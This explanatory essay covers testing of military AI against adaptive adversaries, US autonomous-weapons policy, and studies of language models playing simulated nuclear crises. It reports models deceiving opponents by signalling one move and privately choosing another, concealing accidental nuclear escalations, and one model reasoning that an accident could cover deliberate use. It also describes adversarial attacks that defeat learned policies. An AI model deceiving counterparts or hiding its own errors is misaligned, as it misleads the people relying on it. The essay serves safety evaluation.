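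Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs Air Force studies and analysis, intends to use AI for both "blue" (American) and "red" (enemy) forces, perhaps with simulated personalities for commanders. Niewood said that the tools for exploring blue's plans "apply equally well on the 'red' side". In an earlier request to industry, the Air Force asked for AI agents that could represent every entity in a game.

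For generating many possible enemy plans, that may be true. But using the same tools to plan for both sides is close to self-play, and the cross-play experiments suggest that this would miss the rival's own habits and what it means by its signals. Niewood seems aware of the problem, since he also said that adversaries may think differently and that the Air Force is working with the intelligence agencies to understand them. They have few examples to study, because China hasn't recently fought a major regional war. Recorded human games helped a great deal in making Diplodocus a usable partner in Diplomacy, but nobody outside China has a comparable record of Chinese commanders in a crisis.

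### Somersaults and a sunken fleet

Two older stories come up often in discussions of military surprise. Neither involved a learned policy choosing actions.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes a DARPA test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). A team spent most of a week training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. The engineers then placed it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected from 300 metres away. The system detected none of them. Two somersaulted the whole way, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling, and another stripped a fir tree and walked up disguised in its branches.

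The system tested was a detector, which only classifies what its sensors pick up, so its errors didn't lead it into further strange situations, as a policy's errors can. The story is an anecdote about one prototype and gives no error rates, but it does show how few resources an attack can need. The Go attacks took hundreds or thousands of days of processor time, while the Marines used a box. They had no copy of the software, but after walking in front of it all week they had a good idea of what it had learned. An adversary trained in simulation would never have found the same trick unless the simulator included boxes.

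The second example is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise that its own organisers spoiled. It combined live forces with computer simulation and had about 13,500 participants and a budget of some $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a state on the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them. When the American ships approached, he attacked first with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats, and in the simulation he sank much of the fleet, including an aircraft carrier.

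The controllers refloated the ships and started again. They then ordered Van Riper's side to switch on its air-defence radars, which made the radars easy to destroy, and stopped it from firing on some of the aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up command of the enemy side before the exercise ended.

The restart was defensible, since thousands of real troops were waiting to take part and would have learned little from an exercise that ended almost as soon as it began. The restrictions are much harder to defend, because they removed the kind of opponent the exercise had just shown to be dangerous. The commanders on both sides were human, so the episode isn't evidence of how learned policies behave, but it does show how an institution may treat a result it doesn't like. If a navy built its training simulator from the second, restricted version, a policy could practise in it for a billion hours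 and score very well without ever facing Van Riper's opening.

By contrast, Libratus's developers worked out replies each night of their match to the unlisted bets that the professionals had used most.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

American rules require tests against opponents who adapt. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons with different degrees of autonomy and does not ban those that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or seek an operator's input. Testers must also analyse unanticipated behaviour.

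Several other provisions are closely related to the research on games. The definition of a failure lists decoys, other enemy actions and unanticipated battlefield situations as possible causes. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software on new data. Changes to a system after its first operational tests need further testing, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that this applies when machine learning alters how a system operates. Many fully autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development begins and again before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if the expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

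These rules are demanding on paper, but it is hard to decide how much testing is enough. Suppose a weapon goes through 1,000 independent test encounters without a failure. If p is its chance of failing in one encounter, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^1000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.003. The testers could then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under about 0.3%. That is a respectable result, but it holds only if the enemy behaves like the opponents in the test. KataGo would have had a nearly perfect record against the best human players until someone used the ring attack against it.

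Whether the ring attack counts as a "realistic and practicable" countermeasure is a matter of judgement, but any state could afford the computing behind it. One could therefore reasonably read the clause as requiring testers to train an adversary against the finished policy. The directive doesn't explicitly require this, and a tester could arguably satisfy its wording with a capable human team and a list of known tricks.

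The directive has other limits that matter in a crisis. It covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to software that advises an officer, even if that software wrongly reports that a frigate is about to attack. Operator-supervised weapons that defend an uncrewed vessel by targeting equipment can skip the senior review but not the testing. The patrol boat might qualify, depending on whether a lawyer classified a crewed frigate as equipment. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but Congress must now be notified of any waiver.

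The testing clause also concerns an enemy who wants to defeat the weapon. A frigate that drifts to show that it is leaving isn't taking a countermeasure. Testers could still include such behavior, since the directive aims to prevent unintended attacks, but the phrase about adaptive adversaries wouldn't prompt them to.

### Is the 2023 text still in force?

The 2023 wording of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons may no longer apply. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. By law it must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, relates the yearly review to the speed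 at which AI is changing, and argues that the rules should treat the software that selects targets as a weapon in its own right.

Reactions to the order were mixed. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" and that updating the directive made sense. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, thought the deadline was tight. Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the definitions rather than starting over, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

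The memorandum has a promising definition of robustness. It requires the national security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is robust, meaning that it keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This requirement covers advisory software as well as weapons. Taken literally, it is a standard that KataGo would have failed. The memorandum calls for standard testing methods within 120 days, and for a plan that includes an AI test range if Congress provides the money, though much of this may stay classified.

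Officials sometimes make the existing rules sound stricter than they are. A Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service says does not mean manual control. A commander can satisfy it by deciding when, where and how to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. In the patrol boat's case, people might have exercised all of that judgment on the day the fleet sailed.

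### Who would do the testing?

The directive gives a large role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 so that people outside the weapons programmes would judge test results. The office oversees standards for realistic testing, approves the test plans of major programmes, and evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have met those standards, including against possible enemy action.

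In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said the cuts would remove duplicated work, and he expected them to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still test their own weapons, and 46 people can set standards for others to apply. But adversarial testing of a learned policy is specialised work. Testers must obtain the finished policy, build or borrow a simulator at least as good as the developer's, train attackers against the policy, and understand why the attackers succeed.

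The office oversees major programmes and any others it selects, but the testing requirement applies to every autonomous weapon. The service that wants cheap drones could easily end up testing them itself, and its testers would then answer to the same leaders as the units waiting for the drones.

### The case for fielding faster

In January 2026 Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the name the administration now uses for the Defense Department. The strategy argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, and it sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. One of its leading projects, Ender's Foundry, aims to speed up AI-enabled simulation and tighten the feedback loop between simulation, development and operations. Another, Project Grant, aims to replace fixed deterrent postures with dynamic pressure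 whose results people can interpret.

Project Grant is the part of the strategy that comes closest to dealing with crises. Adjusting pressure to a rival's responses requires some model of what those responses mean. If that model is developed in simulators whose red side resembles the blue side, it may misread a withdrawal as confidently as the patrol boat did. No public evidence shows that Project Grant would work this way, and the emphasis on interpretation may mean that analysts check each step. But the directive's testing clause would not apply to such a system if it only gave advice.

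Other plans add to the time pressure. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a project to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one command, with initial capability due by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems at scale and "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means spending less on the weapons than the enemy loses to them.

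There are good arguments for fielding these systems quickly. Rivals are developing them too, and an army that waits for certainty may face them without any of its own. Jamming can cut the link to a human operator, and a drone that needs constant instructions may then be useless. *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, argued in July that machines can outperform human operators in some situations. The directive itself accepts that minimising failures doesn't mean never attacking.

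Perhaps the best argument for using systems early is that the results of long testing programmes go out of date. An opponent's tactics can change in months, so a weapon that passes three years of trials may have been tested against tactics the enemy no longer uses. Early use of small, cheap systems reveals problems that no test range would have shown, and engineers who fix software every week will respond faster when a real surprise comes. KataGo improved against known attacks in much this way.

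### The case for more adversarial testing

KataGo improved because researchers reported the flaws they found. A rival that finds a flaw in a warship's learned policy has a strong reason to keep it secret until it is worth using, so months of trouble-free service would be weak evidence that the policy has no flaws. Early use mostly reveals failures caused by chance or careless opponents, and it also lets the rival watch how the policy behaves.

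A week after the White House order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if a revised directive sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the human judgement that commanders can exercise. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on them and on an instruction from Hegseth, also in January, that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models.

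Adversarial testing need not take years. Most of the attacks on simulated robots and Go programs needed far less training than their targets had, and a few weeks of such a search would add little to a weapon's development schedule. Finding moves that the simulator lacks is slower, because it takes inventive people with time, props and permission to expose the programme's failures. It also takes controllers who don't overrule the results.

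Frequent updates make a policy harder both to test and to attack. In Go, finding a new attack took far more computing than repairing a known flaw, so a navy that revised its policy every week would soon be using versions that nobody had seriously tried to attack. A rival would also struggle to keep up, and an attack that worked on last month's version might fail on this month's. But this protection is unreliable, since some of the Go attacks also worked on related networks, and a broad weakness like the ring survived years of revisions.

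How much testing is worth the delay depends mostly on how much harm one failure could do. If a cheap drone is fooled by a cardboard box, its owner loses the drone but learns from the failure. One failure by a policy that may fire first on a frigate, or advise someone who can, might start a war. For that policy, it would be worth paying an outside team to train adversaries against the finished version, and asking officers who know the rival navy to act out a withdrawal in front of it.

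## How do language models behave when a simulated crisis changes?

An officer could describe the drifting frigate to a large language model in a sentence or two. A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. It takes in written text, called a prompt, so it isn't limited to distance, bearing and speed as the patrol boat is. Its training text probably included material about ropes and propellers, so if the prompt mentions a rope trailing behind a vessel, the model may well work out the danger.

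This flexibility makes it hard to decide what counts as out of distribution. KataGo's developers could count how often ring positions came up in its training games. A language model has probably never been trained by playing out the particular crisis in its prompt, but its training text includes a great deal about crises, and outsiders can't inspect that text. A prompt can also use only familiar words to describe a situation that nobody has written about.

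Language models can also go wrong when a scenario is familiar. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes Napoleonic wargames played by language models in which France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events in the game. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the models were reciting history instead of reasoning about the position. The CoinRun policy that kept running to the right after the coin had moved failed in a similar way.

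Researchers cannot directly measure how far a crisis lies from a model's training text, so they change one part of a simulated crisis and see whether the model's choices change. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early studies from 2024. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases the game ended in nuclear use. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis game that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' responses shifted when the scenario changed. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

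### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how language models behave over many moves, when each side can build a reputation and exploit the other's. He had Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

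Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent in writing, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time, and each saw the other's signal and action only on the following turn, so a signal couldn't warn of the action it accompanied.

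The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven were hostile but not nuclear, from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. The other ten involved nuclear weapons, the most extreme being an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, but Payne's program gave each one a number from −95 to 1,000, with a first nuclear strike on a military target at 450.

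After each turn, the program moved territory towards the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap between their escalation levels. A lead of five points won the game outright. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces, and threats against cities gained little territory until a player had used a nuclear weapon. Still, a player gained territory mainly by escalating further than its opponent.

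### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win. The table leaves out wins in games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action on the ladder, open-ended | Average action on the ladder, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
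| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

Claude's own play hardly changed. Its win rate fell largely because GPT-5.2 played differently: Claude won all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 gave up ground turn after turn and seldom raised the stakes. With one, it often held back until it was about to lose. In a contest over mineral rights, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn and chose a nuclear strike, writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It won that game. (A model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice, but here they fit what it did.)

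In a twelve-turn simulated stand-off with GPT-5.2, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11. It noted that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on an earlier nuclear threat, and forecast a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities, and won. Claude was the best forecaster of the three models, missing the opponent's move by 85 points on average, but its forecast was wrong on the turn that decided this game.

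A safety tester who ran only open-ended games could make the same mistake and describe GPT-5.2 as restrained. The model took an action rated 450 or higher in 17% of those games and in every game with a deadline. Payne concludes that testers should vary time pressure as well as scenarios and opponents.

The sample is small, but luck alone probably does not explain the pattern. If the deadline had made no difference, the chance of all six of GPT-5.2's wins falling outside its four open-ended games would be about 3% (28 of the 924 ways to place six wins among twelve games). The same calculation gives 3% for Claude, but the two results are not independent because the models played each other in six of the games.

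A bigger problem is that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. The open-ended ones were about alliances and shifting power, while those with deadlines included an enemy plan to overthrow the government and an enemy nuclear attack that seemed imminent. The overthrow prompt contained the words "all options must be considered", and the nuclear prompt contained a statement that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

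Two details suggest that the deadline mattered. Nobody's survival was at stake in the contest over minerals, yet GPT-5.2 went nuclear when time ran out. Payne also reports that in earlier rounds, when the program didn't enforce the deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even with a prompt stating that survival depended on striking first. A cleaner test would be to run each scenario many times both with and without a deadline.

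### How often did the models use nuclear weapons?

Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets short of all-out war, in 95% of the games. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* instead gives 95% as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes. These are very different claims, and the way Payne counted leaves room for confusion.

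The figure of 95% of games with tactical nuclear use counts every action rated 450 or higher. But the escalation ladder places threats against cities at 850 and 950, above actual strikes on military targets, so a game in which one side only threatened cities could be included. Claude's highest action was typically the threat at 850, and it never went on to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear weapons were probably used deliberately in fewer than 95% of games, though such use was clearly not rare.

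A critique on a discussion forum, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, adds that even the most aggressive model took actions at or above the tactical level on at most 11% of its moves. Both figures can be right, since games lasted nearly 16 turns on average and a game counted if it included even one such move. The figure per game matters more for a crisis, because a single nuclear strike can change the rest of it.

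No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of moves. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but it's less surprising given the scoring, since conceding would only have lost more territory. A real government has reasons to concede that the program left out, such as keeping its citizens alive.

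Nuclear moves also rarely made the other side back down. Payne found that opponents de-escalated on the next turn in only 25% of cases and otherwise held steady or escalated further.

### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne added accidents to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure. When a model chose one of the ten nuclear options, the program had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew the move was unintended.

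There were 46 accidents, spread over 18 of the 21 games. The program told the affected model about the accident and prompted it to consider explaining, but no model told its opponent that a move had been unintended. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Claude wrote that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. The drifting frigate's signal could be misread in much the same way.

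All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. In one case GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one step below all-out war, and in the other a campaign of strikes on military targets, three steps below. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" all-out war, but he makes clear in the main text that it did not.

One objection in the forum critique is that accidents could only make matters worse, and another is that Payne included them in his totals of what the models did. Both seem fair. A real failure might just as well stop an attack. Accidents also affect the evidence on deception. Payne's main example of GPT-5.2 exploiting a reputation for bluffing is the campaign of strikes that became all-out war. But on that turn GPT-5.2 had announced the campaign and then chosen it, so the gap between its signal and the recorded action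 came entirely from the accident.

The finding that the models did not disclose their own accidents seems more secure, because it doesn't depend on how often the program produced them. It may still partly reflect the rules. Admitting an accident would have gained no territory, and staying silent might have frightened the opponent by making the model look reckless.

### Does the escalation come from the models or from the game?

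League and Dawson later ran the closest thing to a replication. In their simulation, two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute, and the AI players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The players avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms.

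League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. Their conclusion is tentative because they ran each version only a few times. They also changed both the goals and the menu of moves from Payne's design, so they can't tell which change mattered. They propose running a single scenario a few hundred times with a single model, varying the goals and the moves separately. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes other simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or continued bargaining.

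Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a competing explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that models have learned from writing about nuclear strategy that is mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been published about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, and their private doubts seldom appear in the training text.

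An experiment on language suggests that both explanations are partly right. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory and carried no risk of retaliation, and the prompt said that the leadership expected to win. The prompt presented the scenario as an academic board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. Five of the nine launched in most runs regardless of language, even when they were already winning. With those incentives, the objective seems to have determined their choice.

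Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent. When it was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Touchent then kept the English prompt but specified which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. The objective was identical, so something the model had learned must account for the difference. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims, which is plausible but untested. The instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, although it seems to add nothing to a prompt already in English. Each figure comes from 30 runs.

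### One model, several different answers

GPT-5.2 appears in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare its behaviour across very different set-ups.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended | Play a long crisis against another model | Action rated 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | Action rated 450 or higher in 100% of games |
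| Touchent | Make the last move against an unarmed opponent | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The four rows measure different quantities, but they show that GPT-5.2 is neither simply cautious nor simply aggressive.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, ran the largest of these tests. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered every version of every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened nuclear force in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, but almost never recommended using it.

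Changing which country the models advised made more difference than urgent wording. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since states have different doctrines. Adding sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, and by at most 8.3 for any model. This suggests that the much larger shift in Payne's games came from something other than alarming words, perhaps from losing as the last turn approached.

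The answers also varied when nothing changed. Models pick their words partly at random, and all five answers to an identical escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of those questions, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a tester who asks once will miss it 80% of the time, and one who asks five times will still miss it about a third of the time.

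Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers of the eight models, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Payne had human answers for comparison, so their studies can't show whether people would have done better with the same prompts.

### A language model against NATO officers

In the one test here with human opponents, the AI player had the opposite problem of being too careful. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers play against a Russia run by ChatGPT 4.0. In the scenario, Russian warships escorted a drilling platform into Norway's economic zone near Svalbard (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The game ran for five turns, covering about a day.

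The prompt told the model to weigh Russia's priorities and the influence of its institutions, and penalised escalation according to the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the United Nations, banned Arctic oil exports and staged video footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés recognised this style of pressure from real Russian behaviour, and it divided them over whether to press on or hold back.

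But the model never made a nuclear threat, and outside experts on Russia found it too logical and measured. They said Russian leaders swing between restraint and sudden, disproportionate action, and often behave as if in a game of chicken. Participants also noticed that the model seemed to add pressure step by step whatever NATO did. Its instructions allowed only small adjustments, such as adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's influence after a NATO attack.

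Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty. A prompt that punished escalation produced a restrained Russia, while a scoring rule that rewarded escalation produced nuclear threats in Payne's tournament. The models also differed, and the Russia result comes from a single game that was compared with expert opinion rather than with a team of people playing Russia. Still, designers who use a language model to stand in for a rival may get back the assumptions they wrote into the prompt. Panda and Reddie make the related point that games between models provide data about models, not about how people would behave.

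Using a language model as both player and referee adds a further risk. In Payne's tournament, fixed rules decided what each move achieved. Matlin (2026) points out in *Position* that in a more open game, the model's output may determine both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. If the model tends to predict that threats provoke attacks, it could write those attacks into the game. Matlin argues that no such game should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit, meaning a documented argument, with evidence, that the use is safe. For now, he would use these games only to look for failures in the models.
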